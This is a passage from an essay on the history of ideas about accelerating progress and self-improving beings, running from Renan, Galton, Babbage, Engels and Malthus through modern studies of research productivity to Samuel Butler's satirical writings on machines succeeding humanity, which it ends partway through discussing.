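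Théoctiste replies that although the thinker will always be limited, knowledge and power are not, and their growth can in turn enlarge the thinker. By applying physiology and selection on a large scale, people could create a superior race, which he calls *devas*, after the gods of India. Each would be worth ten of us. They might survive only in artificial surroundings, as some garden plants do, and making one would take expensive apparatus, slow processes, laborious selection and a complicated education. He says that nature has done what it could and science must take over.

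Renan used garden flowers, Malthus's example of the limits to improvement, to show how to get around those limits. Gardeners produce double flowers by transforming the plant's reproductive organs. Théoctiste imagines that science might similarly divert the body's energies from reproduction to the brain. He does not mention that beings made this way might have few or no children, so each generation would have to be made artificially.

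This is closer to a closed loop than anything in Galton, because knowledge changes the people who have it. Condorcet had hoped for the same thing, but he expected it to come gradually through schooling, whereas Renan's scientists bring it about deliberately. The loop is still incomplete, because Théoctiste never says that *devas* would make better *devas*, or make them sooner, although they would be the obvious ones to do it. Nor does anyone in the book expect rapid change. In the preceding dialogue, Théophraste observes that the acceleration of science is barely a century old, but he treats the immensity of time as the decisive factor, and asks what humanity will be in ten thousand or a hundred thousand years. In the theologian James Orr's summary, in a note called *Renan's Eschatology*, the universe finally comes together in a single all-knowing and all-powerful being, who raises the dead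 to repair the injustices of the past. Orr thought this absurd, but suspected that Renan meant it seriously.

Renan is much clearer about displacement. Humans would be almost as insignificant to these new beings as animals are to us, and the new beings would use us as we use animals. Théoctiste remarks that people hardly notice the countless tiny creatures they crush with each step. He is untroubled because he assumes that greater intelligence brings greater goodness, and that it would therefore be a joy to serve such masters. He gives no argument for this assumption, though everything reassuring in the dream depends on it.

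Renan expects resistance. Ordinary people would sense the danger and persecute chemists and physiologists more harshly than the Inquisition persecuted heretics, until owning a chemistry book was as risky as owning a book of alchemy had been in the Middle Ages. He suggests that the most dangerous time in the life of a planet is probably when the aims of science become known. He thinks thousands of humanities may already have perished at that point, but that one will get through. Chalmers would class this resistance as deliberate prevention, a kind of defeater, and Renan thinks it may usually succeed.

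In *L'élégie transhumaniste de Renan (1876) et sa critique par Péguy (1904)*, the historian Moatti (2025) reads Renan's dialogues as a very early statement of transhumanism, the project of using technology to go beyond the human condition. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, in an essay published by Literary Hub, argues that people could imagine something more than human, yet not supernatural, only after Darwin made evolution a public subject in 1859. Renan fits this account well, but Condorcet fits it less well because he asked 65 years before Darwin did so whether human faculties might rise without any known limit, although he was thinking of better human beings, not their successors.

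Théoctiste adds that if any country brought about the rule of superior beings, it would be Germany, which he thinks cares little for equality or even for individual dignity.

### What eugenics led to

Governments adopted Galton's idea, not Renan's. Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of human stock, and in his later essay he hoped that its ideals might eventually gain a kind of religious sanction, though he wanted careful study to come first. He preferred rewarding marriages among the gifted to punishing anyone. But his caste scheme aimed to eliminate B, and contempt for whole peoples was part of the programme from the beginning. In 1865 he wrote that the "feeble nations" were necessarily giving way to nobler ones. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he ranked the races by ability, relying partly on travellers' unsystematic impressions.

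Malthus had expected that nobody would impose celibacy on large numbers of people for the sake of breeding, but governments later used compulsory sterilisation for that purpose. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, more than half of the American states followed, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927. American doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws, many of them poor women whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded". The Scandinavian countries passed sterilisation laws too.

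These laws could not have achieved their purpose even where a condition was hereditary. Many such conditions appear only in people who inherit a faulty gene from both parents. If one person in 10,000 has the condition, about one in fifty carries a single copy of the gene without having the condition. It would take a hundred generations, or some 2,500 years, of sterilising everyone with the condition to halve the frequency of the gene. No eugenic programme produced an abler generation, let alone one that could improve its successors faster.

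The Nazi government passed its own sterilisation law in July 1933, less than six months after taking power, and German doctors sterilised about 400,000 people. From 1939 doctors and officials murdered patients with mental illnesses and disabilities, whom they described as a burden on the nation's health. They had killed about 70,000 in gas chambers by August 1941, and they continued to kill patients with starvation and lethal drugs until the end of the war. Men who had run those gas chambers went on to run the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, where they murdered more than a million and a half Jews.

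## Babbage and Engels on the compound growth of science

Selective breeding works at the pace of human generations, and none of its advocates explained why it would speed up. Writers who took human ability as given and looked only at knowledge came closer to a formula for accelerating progress. Turgot and Condorcet had described how discoveries lead to further discoveries, but neither said how much faster a larger stock of knowledge would grow. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, wrote in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that a larger stock of knowledge gives people more power to add to it. In *Outlines of a Critique of Political Economy* (1844), Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's collaborator, wrote that science advances in proportion to the knowledge it inherits, which converts directly into an equation.

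### Babbage's contrast with gravity

Babbage's book grew out of visits to English workshops, which he made partly to learn how to get the parts of his engine built. In the closing chapter, which looks to the future, he observes that manufacturing depends on the exact sciences and that every further improvement will need a closer connection between the two. He also thinks the division of labour applies to mental as well as manual work, so a country does best when theorists and practical people each keep to what they are good at.

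Babbage argued that manufacturing also helps science. Research takes education, leisure and money, and he expected the next generation of English scientists to come largely from the sons of rich manufacturers, who had all three. By his account, a saltpetre maker in Paris had discovered iodine and a manufacturing chemist in Marseilles had discovered bromine. He thought the country would also gain talent that is often wasted in unsuitable circumstances. Turgot and Condorcet had expected schooling to prevent this waste, whereas Babbage relied on family wealth.

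Babbage's boldest claim is that knowledge follows "laws quite opposite to those which regulate the material world". Gravity weakens rapidly with distance from its source, but knowledge, he writes, becomes larger the further people advance from its origin, and gives them more power to extend it.

Gravity weakens with the square of distance. If the power to make discoveries weakened with the square of knowledge, the exponent φ in the growth law would be −2. With K starting at 1 and a = 0.1 a year, the first doubling would take 23 years, the second 187, and each later one eight times as long as the one before. Babbage claims that this power increases as knowledge grows, so φ must be above 0.

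He does not say how far above. Near the end of the chapter he suggests that the dominion of mind over matter may advance with an "ever-accelerating force". This phrase does not imply exponential growth, let alone runaway growth. A dropped stone also accelerates, but the distance it has fallen grows as the square of the time, and the growth law produces a curve of that shape when φ = 0.5. Babbage is cautious about the suggestion, writing only that "it may possibly be found" to be true and conceding that a sober philosopher might see little connection between his forecasts and the past.

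Babbage was more confident that discoveries would not run out. He argued that people had cultivated very few of the known plants and had made equally little use of animals and minerals. Each of these, he thought, contains other useful substances, which people can combine in countless ways. He concluded that existing knowledge bears a "constantly diminishing ratio" to the field of possible discoveries in view, which grows faster.

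Combinations show how this could happen. A chemist with 10 substances can mix them in 45 different pairs, and a chemist with 50 can mix them in 1,225, so five times as many substances allow about 27 times as many experiments. This is a good answer to Perrault, who thought that few discoveries remained, but a weaker one to Thorstad, who compares researchers to fishermen who have to work harder for each remaining fish. Most of the 1,225 mixtures may be useless, and chemists would have to test them to find the useful ones.

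Babbage accepted that particular inventions have limits. Earlier in the book, he grants that each kind of machine has a conceivable maximum of perfection, and that "the last advances are usually the smallest". Malthus had made a similar point about sheep. But Babbage thought it impossible that every kind of machine would reach its limit, and he noted that even a small late improvement matters a great deal when thousands of factories adopt it. Overall progress could then continue even as each line of invention slowed, provided that people kept starting new ones.

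### When the coal runs out

Babbage considered one more obstacle, that people might know how to do things but lack the physical force to do them. He answered that knowledge generates force, as the discoveries behind the steam engine had in effect added "millions of hands" to the population of Britain. In an earlier chapter he calculated that if each of the half a million people who travelled on the Manchester railway every year saved an hour, the total would be 50,000 working days of ten hours, equal to the labour of 167 men, with no increase in the food the country consumed.

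Steam engines burn coal, however, and Babbage thought the world's mines might eventually be exhausted, though people would probably have invented other sources of heat long before then. He suggested that the tides, which lift an enormous mass of water twice a day, could drive machinery. He had visited Ischia in 1828 with a committee of the Royal Academy of Naples and seen springs boil after workers deepened them by a few feet. He thought drilling a little deeper would release high-pressure steam. Iceland had both volcanoes and glaciers, so he suggested its people might store power by liquefying gases, with help from the ice, and sell it abroad.

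Condorcet had also argued that new methods would arrive before the old ones gave out. Babbage's version is stronger because he names the substitutes, and some of them have worked. Iceland, for example, now uses power from its rivers and hot springs to smelt imported ore into aluminium for export. But his argument concerns one shortage, and he could not show that every future shortage would have a substitute, or that people would find it in time.

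Babbage's scheme includes accumulation and feedback but not self-improvement. On the last page he writes that human reason is probably "the lowest step in the gradation of intellectual existence", since it would be unphilosophical to suppose that other worlds are uninhabited. In his account, God placed the higher beings on other planets, and humans neither create nor compete with them.

### Too many people

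Babbage asked whether people would have enough power, whereas Condorcet and Malthus had asked whether they would have enough food. Near the middle of his chapter on the future, Condorcet worries that progress in industry and farming will make each generation larger than the last, and that the population may eventually outgrow its food supply. Population and happiness would then decline or fluctuate, and human improvement would have reached its limit.

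He answers first that the danger is very remote, and that by the time it arrives people will know things his contemporaries could scarcely imagine. Nobody could say how far they might develop the art of turning the elements into food. He also answers that reason will have advanced along with science. People will understand that their duty to future generations is to give them happiness, not merely existence, and will stop "encumbering the earth with useless and wretched mortals". Population could then stop growing without anyone starving.

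Malthus replied in his *Essay* of 1798 that Condorcet had described the swings correctly but put them in the wrong period, since they had gone on throughout history. He thought the second answer hinted at promiscuity or something equally unnatural, by which he evidently meant contraception.

Malthus's main argument is that population, when nothing checks it, grows in a geometrical ratio (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), while food grows at best in an arithmetical ratio (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). His evidence for the first ratio was the United States, where population had doubled in twenty-five years. At these rates, after three centuries population would be 4,096 times its starting level and food 13 times. In the growth law, the geometrical ratio corresponds to φ = 1 and the arithmetical ratio to φ = 0.

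Malthus supported his ratio for population with American figures, but he based his ratio for food on what seemed conceivable. He granted that Britain might double its produce in the first twenty-five years, but thought nobody could expect it to grow by more than the same amount in each later period. He meant this as a generous allowance to his opponents.

### Engels's third element

Engels attacked the allowance. He wrote his essay at 22, while working for a cotton firm in Manchester that his father partly owned. He hated Malthus's theory, which he called a "hideous blasphemy against nature and mankind", and blamed hunger on competition instead. In an unplanned market, he argued, factories and fields could stand idle while people who wanted to work starved, and economists had invented overpopulation to explain this. He thought Malthus had correctly noticed that the number of people presses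 on the number of jobs, but had mistaken jobs for food.

Engels also cited the Scottish writer Archibald Alison, who calculated that Britain could within ten years grow enough corn for six times its population. Engels added that people cultivated no more than a third of the earth, and that known improvements could raise the yield of that third sixfold or more. These gains would only postpone the problem if population doubled every twenty-five years. It would grow sixfold in about 65 years, and eighteenfold, enough to use up the whole earth at the improved yield, in little more than a century.

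Engels answered Malthus by arguing that science grows at least as fast as population. He conceded that the amount of land is fixed and that the harvest may not increase in proportion to labour, which grows with population. But he said economists always ignored a third element, science. Two chemists alone, Humphry Davy and Justus Liebig, had in his view done an enormous amount for nineteenth-century farming. Population increases in proportion to the size of the last generation, he argued, and science advances "in proportion to the knowledge bequeathed to it by the previous generation". He concluded that science also grows in a geometrical progression, and asked, "And what is impossible to science?"

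Let K be the stock of knowledge that one generation leaves to the next, and let c be a fixed fraction. Engels's sentence then becomes

K(next) = K + cK = (1 + c)K

After n generations the stock is (1 + c)ⁿ times its original size, which is exponential growth, the growth law with φ = 1. Engels states this law more exactly than anyone discussed so far, and he draws the mathematical consequence himself.

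### What the equation assumes

Engels's conclusion depends on the size of c, which he never estimates. The table uses Malthus's period of twenty-five years and compares Malthus's two series with Engels's equation for three values of c.

| Years | Population | Food (Malthus) | Science, c = 1 | Science, c = 0.5 | Science, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
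| 50 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 75 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 16 | 5 | 16 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 125 | 32 | 6 | 32 | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| 300 | 4,096 | 13 | 4,096 | 130 | 14.6 |

Science keeps up with population only if c is at least 1. With c = 0.25, science grows geometrically but stays below Malthus's arithmetical series for 275 years. Geometrical growth alone therefore doesn't show whether science would keep up over the next few generations, the period Malthus and Engels were arguing about.

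Engels's argument also requires science to increase the food supply, and on this point it is stronger than he made it. Suppose that the harvest is proportional to knowledge and to the square root of the number of workers, so that four times as many people on the same land grow only twice as much. When the population doubles, the extra workers raise the harvest by 41 per cent, and knowledge has to raise it by only another 41 per cent to keep pace. A c slightly above 0.4 is enough. But if doubling knowledge less than doubled the harvest, c would have to be larger.

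The equation also leaves out the number of discoverers, although Engels was arguing about a growing population. If a fixed share of people are geniuses, as Turgot implied by comparing genius to gold in a mine, the number of discoverers doubles with the population every twenty-five years. The stock of knowledge soon doubles every twenty-five years too, even if each discoverer adds the same amount however much is already known. Engels would then be right that science grows as fast as population, but wrong about the reason, because inherited knowledge would not contribute to further discovery.

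If Engels was right about inherited knowledge and Turgot was right about the effect of population, science would grow much faster. Suppose its growth rate, c, starts at 0.25 per 25-year period and doubles with the population each period. The stock of science then grows from 1 to 1.25, 1.9, 3.8, 11 and 56, passing the population, which grows from 1 to 32, within 125 years. Progress keeps accelerating for as long as the population grows. Engels had both premises available but did not combine them.

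Engels may not have been committed to the exponential law. In the *Dialectics of Nature*, which he drafted in the 1870s and never finished, he wrote that since Copernicus the sciences had gained force in proportion to the square of the distance in time from their starting point. Quadratic growth is eventually slower than any exponential growth. The image resembles Babbage's and inverts the law of gravity, under which force decreases with the square of the distance.

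Food production has so far supported Engels's view. Since 1961, the cereal harvest has more than tripled while the world's population has grown by a factor of about two and a half, and synthetic fertiliser, a product of chemistry, accounts for much of the extra grain. Condorcet's second answer also came true. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world because people choose to have fewer children, so science has not had to keep pace with a population that kept doubling every twenty-five years.

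### Morgan's hundred thousand years

The American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan argued in *Ancient Society* (1877) that progress over the whole of human existence had been "not rigorously but essentially geometrical", because every piece of knowledge became "a factor in further acquisitions". He divided the past into savagery, barbarism and civilisation. To compare the three, he worked backwards, removing from human knowledge first the telegraph and the steam engine, then iron and field agriculture, then pottery, and finally the bow, fire and speech.

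He then assumed that humans had existed for a hundred thousand years and gave 60,000 of them to savagery, 35,000 to barbarism and 5,000 to civilisation. He derived these lengths largely from the law, reasoning that if progress is geometrical, the first stage must have been the longest. The lengths are therefore not evidence for the law. Ancient tools gave him some independent support because they showed gradual improvement, but they could not date the stages.

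Morgan suggested that progress relative to the existing sum of knowledge was greatest in savagery and least in civilisation, and we can check this against his own figures. If knowledge had doubled every 5,000 years throughout, it would have grown 4,096-fold in savagery (twelve doublings), 128-fold in barbarism (seven) and twofold in civilisation (one). A constant doubling time therefore implies Morgan's claim. But it is hard to believe that knowledge only doubled between the first writing and the telegraph. If it grew more than that, the doubling time had shortened, and growth over the whole period was faster than geometrical.

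Unlike Babbage and Engels, Morgan also writes that the human mind "necessarily grew and expanded" with its inventions, and that the brain itself gradually enlarged. He partly attributes the slowness of the first inventions to early people's weak abstract reasoning. Together, these statements describe self-improvement: inventions enlarge the mind, and a larger mind invents more easily, which is the step missing from Condorcet's account of inherited improvement. But the process runs over tens of thousands of years, and nobody directs it.

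Morgan was wrong about the biology, at least for most of the inventions on his list. Human brains reached roughly their present size well over a hundred thousand years ago, before anyone made a bow or a pot or planted a field. His belief that minds grow with inventions also led him to rank peoples by their inventions. He attributed "inferior mental endowments" to Native Americans and described the "Aryan family" as the sole leader of modern progress, although he himself explained the pace of invention in the Americas by their isolation from the rest of the world.

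### Twenty doublings in the number of papers

Neither Babbage nor Engels had any measurements of science. In the twentieth century the historian Derek de Solla Price counted scientific publications and arrived at Engels's law, summing it up as "the bigger a thing is, the faster it grows". Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, tested it on four databases of publications, the longest of which runs from 1670 to 2018. For each year, they added up all the publications to date, and they filled the gaps in the shorter series with statistical estimates.

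A single exponential curve gives growth of 4.1 per cent a year, which doubles the total every 17.3 years. Over the whole period that makes about twenty doublings, a millionfold increase. Price had expected the curve to flatten into an S, since money and people for research are limited. Bornmann and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted publications as a whole better than an S-shaped one, though the S-shaped curve fitted slightly better for the physical and technical sciences taken separately.

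Both curves fitted far worse than a series of four or five exponential segments with different rates. In the supplement to their paper, Bornmann and colleagues give a doubling time of 24.5 years for the earliest segment, almost exactly the time in which Malthus thought population could double. They relate the later changes in rate to industrialisation and the world wars. Milojević, in an article for the OECD, also reports that output has grown roughly exponentially since 1900 but at varying rates, and fastest just after the Second World War, when it doubled in nine years.

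The pattern roughly fits Engels's progression, but not his explanation, which would give a constant growth rate if c never changed. War and economic growth affect science from outside. Bornmann and colleagues treat money as an input to research, and they found that in Britain, where long records exist, the economy grew only slightly more slowly than the number of publications. Their economic figures include inflation, so the real economy grew even more slowly.

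Papers are also a poor measure of knowledge. If every scientist writes one paper a year and the number of scientists doubles every 17 years, the number of papers will too, whether or not earlier papers help anyone write later ones. To find out whether knowledge speeds its own growth, we have to separate the results of research from the number of people doing it.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

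Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made that separation for a range of industries, products and firms. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and they found that the number of researchers was rising substantially while their productivity was falling sharply. The best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. The pattern is similar in the American economy as a whole, where, according to Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020), the number of researchers has multiplied while productivity growth has risen and fallen only by small amounts.

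This makes it possible to estimate φ for chips. Doubling every two years for 44 years gives 22 doublings, or about four million times the original density. Over the same period, the percentage improvement per researcher fell to an eighteenth of its initial value. This puts φ, the exponent for a fixed number of researchers, at about 0.81 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress.

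An exponent of 0.81 supports Babbage, since accumulated knowledge did make researchers better able to add to it. The average researcher added about 230,000 times as many components per chip each year at the end of the period as at the beginning. But Engels's law requires an exponent of 1. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would take about 14 per cent longer than the one before, and by the end of the period a research force of the original size would have needed about 36 years for the next doubling.

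The result depends partly on the choice of units. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft of the study, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find if one compares the number of researchers with the percentage rate of improvement, but questions that benchmark. The objection is fair, because researchers have become vastly more productive when measured by components added. If each doubling instead counts as one new unit of knowledge, eighteen times as many people now produce the same number of units a year, and φ is below 0. We cannot tell from the data whether a denser chip embodies four million times as much knowledge or only 22 units more.

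For testing Engels, however, the percentage rate is the right benchmark, because he claimed that knowledge grows in proportion to its size. In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom and colleagues explain that growth has stayed exponential because increased research effort has made up for falling productivity. In the growth law with a rising number of researchers, knowledge grows at a steady exponential rate as long as the number of researchers also grows exponentially. If φ is 0.81, knowledge then grows about five times as fast as the research force.

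Science has continued to grow geometrically, but this growth has depended on the number of researchers, which Engels left out of his argument. That number has grown much faster than the population because governments and companies have put an increasing share of people into research. The share cannot rise forever, so this source of growth is limited, as is the supply of untaught talent that Turgot and Condorcet hoped to reach.

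## Machines that improve and multiply

In nearly every account of progress so far, people make the discoveries, so their number and ability limit the pace. A machine that could improve itself would escape this limit. The idea appeared in 1847 in the *Primitive Expounder*, a small religious newspaper in Michigan. After reporting on a new calculating machine, the writer asked whether such machines, once perfected, might find a way "to remedy all their own defects" and then produce ideas that no human mind could reach.

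### A thinking machine near Cincinnati

The sentence now often appears in histories of the "technological singularity", the moment when machines more intelligent than people would transform the world. An archived Wikipedia article, *Technological Singularity*, quotes it between Engels and the computer pioneer Alan Turing. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* lists it first. Both credit R. Thornton, the newspaper's editor.

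The paper served the Universalists, who believed that God would eventually save everyone. It came out in Jackson and Ann Arbor between 1843 and 1848, according to the source note for *Some Michigan vital records, arranged by counties* (2004), a database of family records taken from the paper. A library catalogue lists the paper's fifth volume, from 1848, as the *Expounder of primitive christianity*, so the name had probably changed by then.

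The full item differs from the excerpt that people usually quote. It opens with the exclamation "A Thinking Machine!" and then quotes the editor of another paper, the *Common School Advocate*. On the way to Cincinnati, this editor had stopped for the night where a man was demonstrating a machine that would supposedly do away with the labour of thinking. It added, subtracted, multiplied and divided, and the demonstrator promised that it was equally good at fractions and higher mathematics. The editor thought such machines would do schools "incalculable injury", because pupils could solve problems by turning a crank. The *Expounder* itself wrote only the closing sentence, about machines that remedy their own defects.

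The usual excerpt omits the words "The Editor thinks that", which makes the other editor's worry about schools look like Thornton's. The forecast is probably Thornton's, since editors often wrote such comments themselves, but the circulating version of the item doesn't name its author.

The remark reads as a joke at a salesman's expense, implying that if a machine could really do our thinking, it might as well think about its own shortcomings. The *Expounder* was commenting on somebody else's report, and the salesman was almost certainly exaggerating. The first commercially successful mechanical calculator, Thomas de Colmar's arithmometer, went on sale in Paris only in 1851.

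The joke nevertheless follows the same order as Good's argument. People improve the machines up to a point, the machines take over their own improvement, and the result surpasses every human mind. In Condorcet's account, by contrast, people always did the improving. But the joke doesn't explain how a machine that multiplies numbers could come to make plans. It also describes a process that ends, because a machine that has remedied all its defects has nothing left to improve. There is no sign that Good knew the passage.

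### Machines that make machines

The most advanced calculating machines of 1847 existed mainly as designs. Babbage had designed a Difference Engine to calculate tables by repeated addition, and then a far more ambitious Analytical Engine to carry out any sequence of arithmetical operations its user supplied on punched cards. According to *The Little Engines That Could've*, a history of these machines, he abandoned the Difference Engine after trying to build it and did most of his work on the Analytical Engine between 1834 and 1847.

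In 1837 Babbage used a calculating engine to make a point about miracles. He could set it to print numbers by one rule for as long as he liked and then switch to another without anyone touching it. A spectator would suspect an intervention, but the designer had arranged the change from the start. Babbage suggested that new species might have appeared in the same way, through laws God had fixed in advance. Charles Darwin saw the Difference Engine at one of Babbage's parties, according to Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines.

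Bullock, who has written about Babbage's 1837 treatise, warns that interpreting such work in modern terms can distort what it meant to the people who produced it. The warning applies to reading the treatise as an early theory of creative machines, because Babbage's engine surprises only the people watching it. Ada Lovelace, who worked with him, wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything".

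Factories had begun to use machines to make other machines by the time of Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator describes the industry of Manchester and calls this sight "the mystery of mysteries". Karl Marx explained the change in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). Craftsmen had built the earliest machines largely by hand, but hand work could not keep up as engines grew larger and needed more exact parts. Manufacturers then had to build machines with machines, and Marx thought that modern industry stood on its own feet only once they did. He singled out the slide rest, which the engineer Henry Maudslay had developed. It holds a cutting tool against turning metal, as a workman's hand used to, but moves it far more regularly.

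Machine tools can also help improve one another. A lathe cuts a screw by following the thread of a guide screw. If an engineer corrects the faults in the new screw and uses it as the guide in the next lathe, that lathe will cut better screws. This feedback works only if an engineer notices and corrects the faults. In Marx's account, machines replace the workman's hand but not the engineer's judgment. He blamed the treatment of factory workers on the owners, who used machinery to extract more labour, and thought that in a different society the same machinery could shorten the working day.

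### Butler's mechanical kingdom

Within a year of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), the American botanist Asa Gray was using boats to explain its theory. He wrote that people alter their boats and keep the best sorts for each purpose, so the first simple boat develops into skiffs, scows and sloops, and the forms in between disappear. If boats could "engender", he added, they would pass on their variations as cattle do. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes this as perhaps the first published analogy between the evolution of species and that of technology.

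Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, already understood Darwin's theory when he asked what it implied about machines such as steam engines. In December 1862, when he was 27, he published a dialogue in the Christchurch *Press* that explained natural selection using the cats that settlers had brought to New Zealand. The cats ate the quail and multiplied, and when food ran short only the strongest and smartest would survive. In a letter included in Butler's posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), Darwin, who did not know the author, praised the dialogue's "clear and accurate" view of his theory and asked a magazine to reprint it.

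On 13 June 1863 the *Press* printed Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Butler begins by observing that machines had advanced with "gigantic strides" from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world, while animals and plants had changed slowly. He proposes to treat machines as a new kingdom of life, which has followed the animals as the animals followed the plants, and supports this with mock natural history. In his account, watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and clocks may one day go extinct like the early saurians. He describes the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a vestigial organ, once broad and flat so that a smoker could rest the hot bowl on a table.

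Butler then asks what creature will succeed human beings as ruler of the earth, and answers that we are making it. (The *Press*'s 1935 reprint of the letter omits the paragraph with this answer.) He says that we give machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power" every day, and that this power will be to them what intellect has been to us. Over the ages, he predicts, we will become the inferior race, and machines will keep us as we keep horses and dogs. They will treat us well, because they will need us to feed them, repair them and help them produce their young. Butler calls this future certain and recommends that people destroy every machine at once. If people find that impossible, he says, this proves that they are already slaves.

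The argument requires machines to improve faster than people, but not at an increasing rate. Suppose that machines start with a thousandth of human ability, on some scale, and gain the same amount every year, while human ability rises a tenth as fast. The machines would overtake people after 1,110 years, even though their yearly gain stayed constant (φ = 0 in the growth law). Butler says that machines have advanced quickly and expects them to keep advancing, but he doesn't say that their progress will speed up.

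### Extra limbs

Two years later Butler argued the opposite in the same newspaper. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night-work"), he describes machines as additions to the human body. He warns readers against the view of "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself, who had mistaken machines for living creatures that would triumph over mankind.

Butler argues that animals never planned their own limbs, which chance and circumstance shaped over millions of years. Our ancestors began to differ from other animals when one of them picked up a stick. Carrying it taught them to walk upright, and they later found that it could also serve as a weapon and a lever. Their minds grew with their bodies as they handled more things and became familiar with them. Butler therefore calls a human being a "vertebrate machinate mammal", with an umbrella for wet weather and a pocket-book for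 a memory, and he describes a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

Butler contrasts this with the bee, whose civilisation hardly changes because she has poor hands and has never thought of adding to them. He argues that people too would have reached their limit long ago without machines. He claims that Chinese civilisation had become just as fixed because it had stopped inventing new limbs, though printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass had all appeared in China first. Where people keep inventing, he writes, the change in their physical powers compared with their surroundings is "greater and greater" every century.

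This essay comes closer to describing self-improvement than the letter about our successors does. People invent tools, using the tools develops their minds, and developed minds presumably invent better tools, although Butler does not state the last step. Morgan told a similar story twelve years later. Butler also describes progress as speeding up, with the phrase "greater and greater", but he does not settle whether it becomes runaway progress.

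Butler's essay makes it harder to separate feedback from self-improvement. Bacon's ruler improves the drawing without changing the hand. Butler treats the ruler as part of the hand, so every better instrument improves the person who uses it. On this view, Turgot's telescope made Galileo a more highly organised being, and the whole history of science becomes a history of self-improvement. The obvious objection is that Galileo could put the telescope down, or lend it to someone else, and would then observe no better than before.

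Butler accepts that limbs of this kind can pass from one owner to another. He satirically concludes that if machines are limbs, a rich man has more of them than a poor one and belongs to a different variety of the species. He calls the Rothschilds, a family of bankers, "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen", and likens people's respect for the rich to a dog's reverence for its master. The 1863 letter also compares people to dogs, but with machines as their masters.

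### "The Book of the Machines"

In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler gave both views to rival authors. The narrator enters a remote country where having a watch gets him into trouble. He learns that the inhabitants had better machines than Europe's until a professor wrote a book arguing that machines would supplant the human race. The narrator translates long extracts from the book.

The professor first argues that although machines have little consciousness now, they may acquire more. An observer who saw the earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball would have denied that conscious beings could ever come from it, yet they did. Nor did the dullness of a mollusc show that nothing cleverer would follow. He also questions where consciousness starts. Some plants close on a fly but ignore a drop of rain, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. If such behaviour already involves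 some consciousness, the better machines may have its beginnings too. If it doesn't, conscious beings have descended from wholly unconscious ones, and machines might also have conscious descendants.

Either way, the argument shows that conscious machines are possible but not that they are likely, because most unconscious things, including nearly all the matter in that hot ball, have never given rise to consciousness. In a later passage, Butler's professor argues that humans and machines differ more in degree than in kind. He concedes that a machine has a narrow range and "shows badly in a dilemma", but says that machines are still in their infancy.

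The professor then considers the objection that machines have no reproductive system. He grants that steam engines do not mate and bear young, but argues that machines have a reproductive system because other machines make almost all of them. Someone may object that people have to make the machines do this. He replies that red clover depends on the bumblebee in the same way, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.

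One objection is that a machine for making thimbles did not come from a thimble. The professor answers that worker ants and bees do not breed either, and that a steam engine is "a city or society" whose parts each have their own special breeders. Improvement seems to have no limit if each generation can pass it on. But he expects it to take a long time, and wonders what the reproduction of machines will look like in twenty thousand or a hundred thousand years.

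His best argument is that people depend on machines. If they lost all their machines, down to knives and clothes, and forgot how to make them, he thinks they would die out within six weeks. In his words, machines "serve that they may rule". Machines cannot fight one another for survival as animals do, so people compete on their behalf. A manufacturer who replaces old machines with better ones prospers, and one who refuses falls behind his competitors. Competition therefore gives everyone good reasons to improve machines and prevents anyone from stopping.

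Dependence alone does not amount to subjection. People would starve without wheat, but farmers still decide which wheat to sow. If mastery means making the choices, people remain the masters of machines. The professor could answer that people hardly have a choice when competition always pushes them the same way. He thinks the change will come so gradually that it will hurt nobody's pride, and that people and machines will never come into conflict.

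He proposes to destroy everything people have invented in the last three hundred years and to forbid further progress. This does not go as far as Butler's letter, which had asked for the destruction of every machine. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, so abolishing it suddenly would leave many people without food.

One opponent writes a serious reply using the theory from "Lucubratio Ebria", arguing that a spade lengthens the forearm and that a leg is only a better wooden leg than anyone can make. The one danger the opponent sees is that machines may make people so nearly equal in strength that weak bodies survive and multiply, until the human body withers into a rudimentary organ. *Babbage Meets Darwin* presents this as Butler's fear about machines, without mentioning that in the novel their defender expresses it. H. G. Wells used a similar idea in *The War of the Worlds* (1898),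 where the Martians are little more than brains that put on different mechanical bodies as needed.

The disagreement is over whether human beings keep up with the machines they make. The professor denies that human intellect will advance enough to offset the progress of machines, while his opponent counts that progress as human progress. The limb theory works well for a spade, which does nothing until somebody picks it up, but less well for machines that begin to regulate themselves, and it would fail for a machine that chose its own work. The Erewhonians side with the professor and destroy all machines invented in the previous 271 years. They agree on that limit after years of argument over whether to spare a kind of mangle popular with washerwomen, which is just recent enough to be destroyed. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country.

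### What Butler meant

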